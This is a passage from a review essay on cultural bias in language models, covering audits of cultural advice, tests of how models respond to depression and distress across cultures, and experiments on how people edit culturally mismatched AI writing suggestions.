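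The two baselines nearly match, which is mildly reassuring about the judges, at least for that pair of countries. But the judges' ratings correlated at only 0.575, and no human rated any of the answers. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges that the judges may share the leanings of the models they rated. Nigerian readers might be insulted by an answer that both judges rate as balanced, or find nothing foreign in one that both label individualist.

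### Choosing among ten legitimate answers

In *CCD-Bench*, Rahman and Salam (2026) tested 17 models without using survey responses as a reference point. They gave the models 2,182 dilemmas on topics such as family, work and education, and asked them to choose one of ten pieces of advice for each. Each option represented one of the cultural clusters in GLOBE, a study of culture and leadership in 62 societies. An OpenAI model wrote each option as a single sentence that did not name the culture, and five reviewers checked that people in the relevant cluster would find it reasonable. Rahman and Salam rotated the order so that each cluster's option appeared equally often in each position.

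A model without preferences would choose each cluster 10% of the time. On average, the models chose the Nordic option 20.2% of the time, followed by Germanic Europe (12.4%), sub-Saharan Africa (11.5%) and the English-speaking "Anglo" cluster (11.3%). They chose the Middle East and North Africa 5.8% of the time and Eastern Europe 5.6%. The other four clusters (Latin Europe, Latin America, southern Asia and Confucian Asia) averaged about 8% each. Every model chose the Nordic option most often, from 16.1% of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. It was also the most common choice in every subject area, including family.

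The models chose the Anglo option barely more often than chance and slightly less often than the African one. When they explained their choices, they cited loyalty to family or group in 38% of cases and gender equality in under 6%. This doesn't look much like American individualism. In the DiSCo test, by contrast, models picked British or American options about twice as often as an even split would predict. In both tests, models favoured parts of the West, but not the same parts, possibly because the researchers worded the options differently.

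The choices are hard to interpret because Rahman and Salam did not put the same dilemmas to people. Their reviewers confirmed that each option was reasonable in its own cluster, but not that all ten were equally good. The OpenAI model may have written the Nordic advice as a tactful compromise, the kind of answer chatbots are trained to prefer. If Egyptians also chose that compromise most often, it would be suitable advice for them. All the prompts were in English, so the test does not show whether an Egyptian who writes in Arabic would get a different choice.

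Still, the models can be compared with each other without a human benchmark. Models from the same company tended to make similar choices, but models from the same country did not. Of the two Chinese models, Qwen grouped with Google's and OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek with Anthropic's and Meta's. A model's developer therefore seems to matter more to its choices than its country of origin.

### Ritual politeness in Persian

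Etiquette is easier to score than advice about marriage, since native speakers often agree on the right reply. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested models on taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people make offers they may not mean and refuse things they may want. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may tell his passenger at the end of a ride to be his guest this time. The passenger is expected to insist on paying, and one who thanks him and gets out without paying has taken a high-context remark literally.

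The researchers wrote 100 role-play scenarios from academic and cultural sources and used GPT-4 to produce variations, bringing the total to 450. Five native speakers reviewed them. About 70% of the original scenarios called for taarof. In the rest, taarof would be out of place, as when an employee brings a traditional tea for everyone and the chief executive must decide whether to accept a cup. The researchers then used GPT-4 to judge whether each reply met the written expectation. Its judgments matched human labels in 94% of a sample of 50.

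Where the situation called for taarof, native Persian speakers replied suitably 81.8% of the time. The five models did so 34% to 42% of the time, about as often as non-Iranians (42.3%) and at best about half as often as native speakers. Heritage speakers, who typically learn the language at home in another country, scored 60.0%. Where taarof was out of place, the models got 76% to 93% right because their usual directness was appropriate.

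Replies that were polite by general standards often failed to meet Persian expectations. A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5% of the replies from Llama 3, one of the five models, as polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations. Its typical mistakes were polite, such as graciously accepting an offer it should first have refused.

Translating the prompts into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score from 36.6% to 68.6% and GPT-4o's by 33 points, while the two smallest models gained 11 to 13 points. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, the effects of language were tiny and inconsistent. One likely reason for the difference is that Persian has set phrases for these exchanges, so a Persian prompt elicits the customary reply, whereas a question such as whether to marry someone has no stock answer. If so, an American who asks in English how to answer his Iranian mother-in-law will get worse help than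 she would get in Persian, although he needs it more.

The human groups had only 11 people each, and the models date from 2024. The scenarios also test how a model behaves in a role play, which can differ from the advice it gives. A model that accepts the free taxi ride in a role play might still explain taarof well to a tourist who asks.

### Conversations with several turns

Single questions give a model no chance to detect a problem and correct its response. *SocialCC* (Wu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) contains 3,060 longer scenarios covering 60 countries. In one, the model plays a Moroccan programmer planning a deadline with her Thai colleague, who is played by a second AI system. The colleague first suggests working on 27 April, a national holiday for their Dutch teammate. He then asks whether everyone will be comfortable with that date, and finally pushes for something that goes against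 Dutch attitudes to leisure.

Llama 3.1 70B detected the initial conflict in 68% of scenarios and Qwen3-32B in 37%, according to AI judges. The Llama model also gave relevant cultural facts in only about half of the scenarios when its partner prompted it. These are older models, and scheduling a meeting is much simpler than advising somebody on a marriage. But Wu and colleagues handled survey data more carefully than the ten-country audit did, using only questions on which more than 80% of a country's respondents agreed. This makes the national answer a fairer standard for any one person, but it leaves out questions that divide a country, which are often the ones people need advice about.

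### When the prompt asserts a custom

*The Culture Within* found that false statements about local customs made models' advice less accurate, and that the effect depended heavily on the model and on how the prompt presented the claim. The study gave 9,261 scenarios to three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3.5 27B. In a typical scenario, a colleague in Thailand has presented a plan full of errors. The Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work, reports that Thais generally avoid direct criticism, so the expected advice is to point out the errors indirectly. The researchers then added to the prompt the false statement that people there generally criticize each other directly.

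Given only the country's name, the models wrote advice that matched the documented custom in 58% to 75% of scenarios. Adding a true statement of the custom raised this to between 93% and 96%. A false statement lowered it to 18% for Llama, 16% for Gemma and 43% for Qwen, below each model's rate when no country was named. Only 5% to 14% of the wrong answers expressed any doubt about the false custom, and nearly all the models' answers presented their advice as the practice of the named country.

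How the prompt presented the false custom made a great difference. The figures below show how often advice still fitted the real one.

| Presentation of the false custom | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed by doubt from the user | 43.2% | 59.5% | 91.0% |
| Passed on as hearsay | 30.5% | 45.0% | 86.0% |
| Stated as a fact | 18.0% | 15.2% | 48.0% |
| Credited to a guide to local customs | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.0% |

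A chatbot that searches the web before answering could therefore give worse advice than one that relies on its training, if the page it finds is wrong. A user who expresses doubt, for example by writing "I think Thais prefer bluntness, but I may be wrong", is also likely to get better advice than one who sounds certain.

The models usually had the right knowledge but failed to use it. In scenarios that Llama had answered correctly from the country's name alone, it still answered correctly only 25.5% of the time when the prompt included the false statement. When the researchers blocked the model's internal access to that statement as it wrote its answer, the figure rose to 88.9%. Extra training on correct answers about each country made the problem worse, because it taught the models to rely on what the prompt stated. Training that included false customs, with answers that corrected them,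 brought all three models to between 85% and 93%, but performance dropped by five to seven points when the stated custom was true.

When the models only had to choose between two options, they picked the documented custom 76% to 87% of the time, well above their scores for written advice. A multiple-choice audit can therefore make a model look more competent than it is when users ask it for advice.

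The study counts deference to the prompt as an error, but deference is sometimes right. A Thai woman who says that everyone in her office speaks bluntly has better information about that office than the Cultural Atlas provides, and cultural humility calls for accepting her account. The researchers warn that a model trained to resist false claims may dismiss a user's accurate account of a custom in their own community. A better adviser would distinguish between what a user reports about her own family or workplace and what she has read about a country. The test doesn't measure this, because its prompts contain only claims about countries.

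### How far wording changes the result

Researchers who audit models usually assume that a model has a stable cultural leaning that any reasonable question will reveal. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges this assumption, citing earlier work in which small changes in wording shifted answers more than the differences in preference researchers were trying to measure.

Nguyen and Ahmad tested the assumption on ten survey questions and 12 models. They asked each question in 30 wordings, then repeated one wording ten times to see how much the answers changed by chance. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

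ratio = (variation between repeats + variation between wordings) / variation between models

Nguyen and Ahmad added the variation in a model's answers between repeats to the variation between wordings, then divided the total by the variation between different models' averages. If a model's answers on a ten-point question vary by 0.3 between repeats and 0.9 between wordings, and the models' averages vary by 1.0, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio above 1 means that one round of questions can't reliably distinguish the model from the average one. This happened in 49 of the 117 cases they could calculate, and the highest ratio was 5.56. GPT-4o exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, so large commercial models can be unreliable too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its most common answer about the acceptability of homosexuality in only four of 29 wordings. Two small models refused so many questions that the researchers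 couldn't place them on the cultural map.

The ratio's denominator is the difference between models, so if all 12 gave nearly the same answer, the ratio would be high even with very little noise. A high ratio is thus a reason to distrust rankings of models, but a much weaker reason to doubt a leaning they all share, such as the one towards Western norms. The Economist placed 25 models on the cultural map in 2026, according to a summary by the investor Tunguz. Most landed in the self-expression half, though far apart from one another. Without results from several wordings of each question, it is hard to tell how much of that distance reflects real differences between the models.

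Audits of advice probably have the same weakness, but few measure it. Jeripity Venkata used one English wording for each dilemma, so it is unclear whether a milder description of the in-laws would have changed the scores. *The Culture Within* suggests that such effects can be large. Moving the sentence about the false custom ahead of the one naming the country, without changing either, raised the share of suitable answers by 21 to 33 percentage points.

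The age of the models tested also limits all these figures. None of these audits covers a model released in the second half of 2026, and several of the models date from 2024. The general lean towards Western norms is the finding most likely to hold for newer models, because it appears across companies, model sizes and methods. The scores of particular models will probably become outdated quickly.

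### From answers to actions

Audits use imaginary users who set out their dilemma in one tidy paragraph, give both sides and never reply. A real user might leave out her country, mention halfway through that her mother-in-law looks after the baby, or ask for a less blunt answer. These messages could correct the mismatch with local norms that an audit would record, or make it worse.

A single score also doesn't show which part of an answer someone would use. Advice that scores 4 for individualism may tell a wife that her career matters and then suggest that she ask her husband's aunt to speak to him. If she follows only the second part, the score is little help in judging the effect of the advice. Even a reliable gap between the score and a well-chosen national average would not show that the advice was bad for her, since the local norm can be the worse guide. Jeripity Venkata describes the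 findings as claims about how models behave and makes no claim about what users want. Finding out whether she shows the answer to her husband, rewrites it or closes the chat would require a study of people.

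## Tests of how models respond to distress across cultures

Someone who asks a chatbot about an arranged marriage usually states the problem, but a depressed woman may write only that she is tired and can't eat. The model then has to judge whether she is ill, how severely, and what help she would accept. Researchers have tested models on parts of this task using written cases, invented personas and old social media posts. None of these studies followed patients, so their results point to possible harms, not observed ones.

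### Bodies, spirits and family

Psychiatrists use the term "idiom of distress" for a culture's customary way of expressing suffering. Connecticut Public's *Why Cambodians Never Get 'Depressed'* (2015) gives several examples. Khmer has no direct translation of "depression", and a Cambodian may say instead that "the water in my heart has fallen". A Haitian may speak of thinking too much, while people in parts of Nepal and India use the English word "tension". According to *Cross-Lingual Mental Health Ontologies for Indian Languages* (2025), the Nepali phrase *man dukheko*, roughly "heart-mind pain", has spiritual, social and bodily senses that are lost when a clinician translates it into a Western diagnosis.

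A correct translation can still use a word that people don't recognize. *Cultural Dimensions of Depression in Bangladesh* (Selim, 2010) describes interviews in which villagers heard a description of a case and said what they thought was wrong. Hardly anyone recognized *bishonnota*, the literal Bengali word for depression, although an earlier survey had used it. The villagers called the condition *chinta rog*, or "worry illness", and described bodily symptoms. They mentioned sadness only when the interviewer asked further. If a chatbot asks a depressed villager in correct Bengali whether he suffers from *bishonnota*, he may well say no.

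The response people expect also depends on what they think caused their distress. *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026) describes how some people in Arab societies attribute distress to the evil eye or to possession by jinn (spirits) and see a religious healer as well as a doctor. People in some Eastern cultures are more likely to see their symptoms as a failure towards others than as an illness, according to *The relations among depressive symptoms, self-esteem, and optimism during adolescence*, a study of nine countries. A woman who believes she has failed her family may want to know how to make amends, which a list of therapists wouldn't address.

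Clinicians often summarize cultural differences in distress as a contrast between bodily complaints in the East and psychological ones in the West. This contrast partly reflects what people are willing to say. *Feasibility, Acceptability and Clinical Utility of the Bereavement and Grief Cultural Formulation Interview* cites research on depressed people in China, for whom headaches and fatigue were a more acceptable way to express distress and led to quicker care. Elsewhere, the *EPA guidance on cultural competence training* warns, such complaints may delay a diagnosis and lead to needless tests. What people disclose also depends on the setting. *The effects of the gender-culture interaction on self-reports of depressive symptoms*, which compares Egyptians and Canadians, cites evidence that people of Arab descent disclose thoughts and feelings more readily on paper questionnaires. Typing to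 a chatbot may be more like filling in a form than facing a doctor, so patterns seen in clinics may not hold for chatbot users.

### Depression symptoms in six countries

Sakai, An and colleagues (2025), in *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, tested whether models reproduce the cultural contrast found in clinical studies. In one study they cite, 60% of Malaysian Chinese patients presented with bodily symptoms of depression, compared with 13% of white Australians.

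The researchers asked each model to answer as a person with depression from Japan, China, India, the United States, Canada or Australia. The model then chose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14, of which five were bodily (such as fatigue) and nine psychological (such as guilt). Half of the prompts also told it to consider the person's cultural background. Each setting ran 100 times, and the researchers scored the result as follows:

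alignment = bodily share for Eastern personas − bodily share for Western personas

A model that chooses bodily symptoms 45% of the time for the Eastern personas and 40% of the time for the Western ones has an alignment score of +0.05. A positive score matches the clinical pattern.

With English prompts, GPT-4o and four small open models matched the pattern in only 3 of 30 settings. When the models could choose several symptoms, the gap between East and West was typically just 0.03 to 0.05 in either direction. MentaLLaMA, a model tuned on mental health data, gave no usable answers because of its safety training.

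Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi raised alignment in 15 of the 30 settings, roughly what one would expect if changing the language shifted the answers at random. The gain was statistically significant only for DeepSeek, and GPT-4o did worse throughout. The comparison is also flawed because the Western personas always answered in English. A model that picks fatigue more often in Japanese, regardless of persona, would therefore appear to have learned something about Japan. Testing an American persona with a Japanese prompt would have shown whether the language or the persona caused the difference.

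The models ranked the symptoms in largely the same order regardless of nationality. In this table, a value of 1 would mean that the models chose a symptom every time.

| Symptom | English prompts | Local-language prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Depressed mood | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Loss of interest | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Anger and irritability | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Disturbed sleep | 0.15 | 0.20 |
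| Change in weight or appetite | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Removing the nationality from the English prompts made little difference in most settings, and the resulting answers were no closer to the Western personas' answers than to the Eastern personas'. So the models portrayed depression the same way for everyone, rather than starting from a Western picture and failing to adjust it.

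This could lead a model to miss an illness, though not in the way the East–West contrast suggests. Fatigue tops the ranking, so a model may take a Chinese user's exhaustion seriously, but it seems more likely to overlook someone who mentions only poor sleep and a lost appetite. Headaches and other pains were not on the list because it came from the DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnosis, which Sakai and colleagues concede may not capture how people elsewhere experience depression. They suspect that safety training explains why the models almost never chose suicidal thoughts. A model could also be bad at choosing symptoms for an imaginary patient but adequate at recognizing them in a real one.

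### The same message in Chinese and English

Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), in *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, gave ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message, meant to suggest mild depression, from a friend who can't concentrate and has no energy. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how depressed the friend was and how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. The researchers varied the language of the prompt and used cultural prompting, telling the model to answer as someone who grew up in China or in the United States would. They ran each of the four combinations of language and culture 100 times per model.

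| Average rating | ChatGPT, English | ChatGPT, Chinese | DeepSeek, English | DeepSeek, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How depressed the friend is | 68.2 | 66.7 | 62.9 | 40.0 |
| Likelihood of recommending a therapist | 81.2 | 72.3 | 70.0 | 46.1 |

Both models recommended a therapist more strongly when prompted in English than in Chinese. The cultural setting in the prompt had less consistent effects. ChatGPT rated the friend slightly more depressed in the Chinese setting than in the American one (68.6 against 66.3), but its recommendation did not change significantly. DeepSeek's recommendation averaged 64.6 in the American setting and 51.5 in the Chinese one. The effects of language and setting added up for DeepSeek. The published averages imply a recommendation rating of about 73 for an English prompt set in the United States and about 36 for a Chinese prompt set in China.

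Some of these differences deserve little weight. ChatGPT's ratings of depression differed by only 1.5 points between languages, which is too small to matter. DeepSeek rated depression at exactly 40 all 200 times in Chinese, and Jia and colleagues could not explain why. The shift in recommendations is more convincing because it appeared in both models, but the evidence for it comes from a single short message.

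People show a similar shift. *Culturally Anchored Mental-Health Attitudes* (Heller, Grant and colleagues, 2024) describes four experiments with 1,120 people who spoke Chinese and English. Participants in both the United States and mainland China endorsed treatment more strongly when they read about it in English. Those who held more traditional Asian values endorsed treatment less when they used Chinese, but these values made no difference when they used English.

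### Competence or stigma?

The models' answers shifted in the same direction as those of real bilingual speakers, but the prompts had asked for answers typical of people from a given background. The shift is therefore limited evidence of cultural competence, because a woman who describes her own symptoms in Chinese gives no such instruction.

Xu and Hu's test in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (2026) is clearer because they changed only the language. They gave GPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen3 standard questionnaires on stigma, and on nearly all of them the answers were more stigmatizing in Chinese. On a 1-to-5 scale for the shame of seeking help, GPT-4o averaged 2.86 in Chinese and 2.33 in English, a large difference. Qwen3 averaged 2.41 and 2.20.

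The models then read social media posts and sorted the writers' depression into four levels, from minimal to severe. The Chinese posts were translations of the English ones, so the correct answers were the same. GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English, compared with 46 and 17 for Qwen3. The downward shift in Chinese was greatest for moderate and severe depression, where a missed illness matters most. The models were not dependable screening tools in either language, choosing the right level less than 45% of the time.

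This is hard to defend as respect for a culture, because translating a post doesn't make the illness it describes milder, although translated English posts may not sound like what Chinese people write. People may also disclose more in their first language. In *Language-Dependent Expression of Anxiety and Depression Symptoms in Japanese-English Bilinguals*, participants scored higher on anxiety and suicidal thoughts in Japanese than in English, though their total depression scores did not differ. If Chinese speakers do the same, a model that discounts what they write in Chinese would underestimate their distress in the language in which they disclose more of it.

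Reluctance to recommend a therapist is easier to defend. Therapy may be expensive or far away, and advising a man to first see a family doctor about his fatigue could be tactful and effective, whereas advising him to keep his troubles to himself would repeat the stigma. Both answers would score low for "recommend a therapist" on Jia and colleagues' scale, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

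A model also shouldn't assume that everyone who writes in Chinese is reluctant. In the human experiments, the reluctance depended on how traditional a participant's values were. It makes more sense for a model to judge severity the same way in every language and adapt how it suggests getting help to the user's circumstances.

*A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome "El Salto"* describes a patient whose anxiety took the form of a bodily symptom known in her culture. The case report advises clinicians to say that feeling *el salto* under stress makes sense, and then to explain that anxiety often causes physical symptoms. This lets the patient keep her own word for what is wrong while learning that treatment exists.

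### Alarm and presumption

A higher rating is not always safer. The friend in Jia and colleagues' message was only tired and distracted, so a score of 81 for recommending a therapist may be too high.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (Aquilina, Li and Lin, 2026) collected 9,587 judgements by Americans of 1,198 Reddit posts from forums for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. When members of the relevant group saw little or no distress in a post, open models agreed with them only 31% to 44% of the time, mostly because the models saw more. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also exaggerated mild cases, while Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. The models' errors seem to differ from those of human outsiders, who did not know which forum a post came from and overestimated distress (18%) about as often as they underestimated it (19%). Telling a model about the community reduced the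 exaggeration but could make it underestimate distress instead.

These groups are not national cultures, and the posts were in English, so the results don't contradict the underestimates in Chinese. They suggest that a model can err in opposite directions for different users. A father who complains about a sleepless week and receives a crisis number may feel foolish and say less next time.

A model can also judge the severity of someone's distress correctly but invent its cause. *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant," to posts by people in distress, including many with suicidal thoughts, and compared six models' replies with and without it. One writer was worried about rent. A model's reply mentioned "financial worries" when the added sentence said the writer was white, but "your immigration status" instead when it said the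 writer was an immigrant.

Gemini 3.8 Flash blamed immigration status in 14% of its replies to immigrants in one set of posts and 34% in another, though nothing in the posts supported this. Rates for other groups were mostly much lower. All six models recognized suicide risk and offered crisis resources about equally often for minority and majority identities, so a standard safety test would not have revealed the problem. Instructions written with a clinician's help cut the false attributions to under 1%, but they also made the models engage less with identity in general.

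Such a reply resembles the nurse's mistake about her Latina patient, except that it comes with sympathy. Goel and colleagues point out that an unsupported guess can still be right, and may then help a person feel understood. But if an immigrant mistakes a wrong guess for insight, she may trust the model more because of it and start to look for the cause of her distress in the wrong place. The researchers did not study how users react, so this is only a possibility.

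### Warmth in the wrong language

A model can diagnose a person's distress correctly and still reply in the wrong tone. *Expressing Social Emotions* (Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 598 European Americans and Latin Americans from an earlier study, who had rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. These included what psychologists call engaging emotions, which tie people together (such as friendly feelings and guilt), and disengaging emotions, which assert the self (such as pride and anger). Latin Americans gave higher ratings than European Americans for engaging emotions and lower ratings for disengaging ones.

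Every model favoured the engaging emotions for both groups. This was wrong for the Americans, even though they are probably the people most written about in the training data. Training models to please may bias them towards friendly feelings. The models' answers also varied much less than people's. On the six-point scale, human ratings were as spread out as if people had used about five points evenly, compared with about three for the models.

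The result for Spanish is more surprising, because every model matched the human study better when the prompts for the Latin American personas were in English. The researchers checked each model against nine findings from that study, adding a point when it showed the same pattern and subtracting one when it showed the reverse. The models scored between 1 and 4 with Spanish prompts. With English prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 2 to 6 and GPT-4o-mini from 3 to 6. The gains came mainly from two findings, one of which was that Latin Americans are more expressive overall.

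Part of the improvement may come from how it was measured. The American personas always answered in English, so if a model uses the rating scale differently in Spanish, the difference looks cultural. Putting every persona into English removes that problem. Even so, the result gives companies reason not to assume that a Spanish version of a chatbot will automatically suit Latin American users. Persian prompts greatly improved models' Persian etiquette and local languages helped with depression symptoms about half the time, but Spanish made results worse here, so developers need to test each language for each task.

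Bhattacharyya and colleagues warn that too much warmth could "feel intrusive or presumptuous" to people who expect reserve. It could also leave an emotion unacknowledged. For example, a man who is furious with his brother may want his anger acknowledged before he talks about closeness. But the models in this test rated emotions for a persona and did not reply to anyone, so the effect on real replies is a guess.

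### ChatGPT-3.5 in Arabic

*Communication Errors in Human–Chatbot Interactions* (Al-Otaibi, Alotaibi and Alsalmi, 2025) examined ChatGPT-3.5's complete replies to 43 questions, which were copied from six consultations on a Saudi mental health forum and entered in September 2023. It found 102 errors. Most were mundane, including 34 grammar or spelling mistakes and 30 repetitions, often of the same advice about breathing exercises and healthy living. The model is long out of date, so these counts are weak evidence about current models.

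The rarer errors are more instructive. Arabic psychology uses *nafsi* for conditions such as anxiety and depression and *aqli* for psychosis, where English uses "mental" for both. ChatGPT used *aqli*, and so told a user that suddenly stopping antidepressants could make them prone to psychosis. A sentence that was unremarkable in English could badly frighten an Arabic reader. In another consultation, the user wrote that a higher dose of the antidepressant sertraline had not helped, and ChatGPT ignored it. A model that overlooks such information might miss an illness that treatment is failing to control.

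ChatGPT also advised Saudi women to avoid alcohol, although it is prohibited in the kingdom and, the researchers note, Saudi women generally do not drink it. They classed this as a social error, among the 69% of errors that would not disrupt a conversation. Only 5% fell into their most serious category, and they concluded that ChatGPT-3.5 could interact effectively even on emotional subjects. But their categories measure whether a conversation can continue, not whether the user would want it to. A woman who reads that advice might laugh it off, or she might decide that the chatbot knows nothing about her and end the conversation. Al-Otaibi and colleagues did not ask any users what they thought of the replies.

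## Experiments on how people use culturally mismatched AI output

Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied how people use AI drafts that don't suit their culture. In the study, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to an imaginary boss in their own language. They wrote the first without help. For the other two, they could click a button to get an AI draft, which they were free to edit, send unchanged or ignore. One draft was low-context and the other was high-context, with more apologies and deference. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

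In one scenario, the writer needs three days off at short notice for a friend's wedding, and the boss usually refuses such requests. The low-context draft says that missing the event "is truly not an option for me". The high-context draft contains five apologies, including one for the "selfish request". In another scenario, the writer objects to the boss's plan to change how the team collects data, and in the third, the writer turns down an extra project.

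### What the writers kept

Sakai and colleagues measured reliance by the share of each final email that came from the draft:

reliance = draft words kept in the final email / all words in the final email

Scores range from 0 for someone who ignores the draft to 1 for someone who sends it untouched. Someone who keeps all of a 100-word draft and adds 15 words of apology scores 100/115, or 0.87. Japanese participants averaged 0.869 with the mismatched, low-context draft and 0.904 with the matched one, so they supplied about 13 of every 100 words themselves when the style was foreign to them and about 10 when it was familiar. The difference is small, though unlikely to be due to chance. American participants averaged 0.937 with the mismatched draft and 0.945 with the matched one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

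The score measures what people add to a draft but largely misses what they delete. A man who cuts the blunt sentence about the wedding and sends the rest unchanged still scores 1, because every remaining word came from the draft. The high averages show that people added little of their own, which is slightly different from accepting everything they were given. Even a few added words can change a message substantially, since 15 are enough for a decent apology.

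### Do mismatched drafts have more influence?

Sakai and colleagues also scored the style of each email by counting 20 kinds of high-context marker, such as hedges, apologies and polite forms of request, per 100 words. When writing without help, Japanese participants used more of these markers than Americans did. The table shows how far each group moved from its unaided style.

| Participants | Change with low-context draft | Change with high-context draft |
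|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

The mismatched draft shifted the style of Japanese emails 16 times as far as the matched draft did, and the style of American emails nine times as far. Sakai and colleagues conclude that a draft disrupts a person's style most when it clashes with that style.

Part of this result is arithmetic. If people keep most of any draft, then roughly:

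shift = share kept × (draft's score − writer's usual score)

Suppose a woman's emails usually contain 9 markers per 100 words, and she keeps 90% of any draft she gets. A draft with 5 markers lowers her count by 3.6, while one with 9.3 raises it by 0.27. These figures are invented, but they come close to the Japanese results. She treats both drafts the same way, and the first changes her writing more only because it started further from her habits.

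Another result fits this explanation. The change score was 0.93 lower for each extra marker in a participant's unaided email, as expected if people ended up near the draft's style wherever they started. This is not proof, because the unaided email dealt with a different scenario, and random variation in its number of markers would also produce a negative relationship.

The statistical tests don't show that a mismatch gives a draft extra influence either. They compare signed changes, so they show that the two drafts led to different emails, which would also be true if both drafts had moved people equally far in opposite directions. Sakai and colleagues cite an interaction between culture and draft of 1.50 markers as confirmation. But American emails differed by 5.43 markers between the two drafts and Japanese emails by 3.93, so the 1.50 difference shows that the choice of draft affected the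 Japanese less. To test for extra influence, researchers would have to divide each shift by the distance between the draft and the writer's usual style. The Japanese participants kept slightly less of the mismatched draft, which suggests a little resistance to it.

A boss in Osaka who receives the email will still notice that the apologies are missing. The share of a draft that people keep matters more for predicting the effect of other drafts. If people keep about nine-tenths of any draft, the effect on their emails depends mainly on how far the model's style is from their own, which an audit can measure without participants.

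### Selected drafts and missing participants

Sakai and colleagues generated 54 drafts, using three models, two languages and nine scenarios, and chose the scenarios with the widest contrast between drafts for the experiment. All three low-context drafts they used came from English prompts, and all three high-context drafts came from Japanese ones. Across the full set of 54, Japanese prompts produced an average of 10.5 markers per 100 words and English prompts 7.8. A Japanese employee who asks for a draft in Japanese will therefore usually get something more deferential than the mismatched draft in the experiment. The study is good evidence of how people respond to a mismatched draft, but offers little evidence of how often they get one at work.

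The results also leave out everyone who did not ask for both drafts, which excludes 3 of the 89 Japanese and 50 of the 139 Americans. At least 24 of the 27 people who never clicked the button were American. Some explained that they wanted to write what they really felt, or that they did not trust AI with delicate matters. People who turn down a draft do not rely on it at all, so the American averages overstate how much of their email Americans in general would leave to AI.

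Afterwards, participants said which draft had felt more natural. Of the Japanese participants, 49% chose the matched draft, 19% chose the mismatched one, 23% found them equally natural and 9% liked neither. Of the Americans, 30% chose the matched draft and 40% saw no difference. About half the Japanese participants could therefore tell which style suited the situation, at least when asked to compare. Yet when they were given the mismatched draft, an average of 87% of the words in their emails came from it.

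This complicates the argument for harm, which assumes that people act on unsuitable output because they don't notice the problem. Some of these writers may have noticed it and decided that fixing it was too much trouble. Sakai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether participants missed the mismatch, trusted the AI's writing, or just wanted to finish. Comparing each person's preference with their edits would help distinguish these explanations. The boss was also imaginary, so a careless email had no consequences for them.

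### Indian and American writers

Shorter suggestions can change what people write about as well as how politely they write it. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, a favourite public figure and a festival, and a request to a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The model often suggested pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

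Indians accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task, and Americans accepted 19%. The AI supplied 53% of the characters in the Indians' finished texts and 42% in the Americans'. With suggestions, the Indians wrote more like Americans and sometimes described their own food and festivals as a Westerner might. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cartoon of a user who means to name the Bollywood star Shah Rukh Khan but accepts the AI's suggestion of Sylvester Stallone.

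They also report that Indians modified at least one suggestion in 63.5% of tasks, compared with 59.4% for Americans, and infer that the suggestions fitted Indians less well. The inference is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because they tested significance by treating 100 random resamples of the same data as 100 separate observations. The percentages varied by four or five points from one resample to the next, so chance could easily produce a four-point gap.

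People may accept a suggestion for reasons that have little to do with trust. Agarwal and colleagues point out that suggestions can be more useful to people writing in a second language. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Japanese participants in the email experiment wrote in Japanese and were still much keener than the Americans to ask for a draft. Sakai and colleagues mention a survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 28% of Japanese, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Countries may differ in how readily people use AI, which would affect how many people send its mistakes.

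The Indian–American difference appeared again in a later experiment with 149 people. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, found that AI supplied 44% of the Indians' text and 18% of the Americans'. Before writing, some participants saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, based on GPT-4o's answers to 15 World Values Survey questions. AI supplied 24% of the text for people who saw one version of the chart, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart. Two other versions produced smaller reductions that could be due to chance.

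Gao and colleagues conclude that people rely less on an AI when they know it has values. However, the group with the clear reduction was also the only one that had not just filled in a 15-question survey about its own values, so its members may have been less tired and more willing to write. Using fewer of the AI's suggestions also doesn't show that people spotted the ones that didn't fit, because most of the suggestions had nothing to do with the values in the chart. Among people who saw a chart, those whose own values were further from the AI's relied on it less. This would be expected if people can use such information, but Gao and colleagues did not assign anyone's values, so something else about those people may explain it.

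### A chatbot that users called disrespectful

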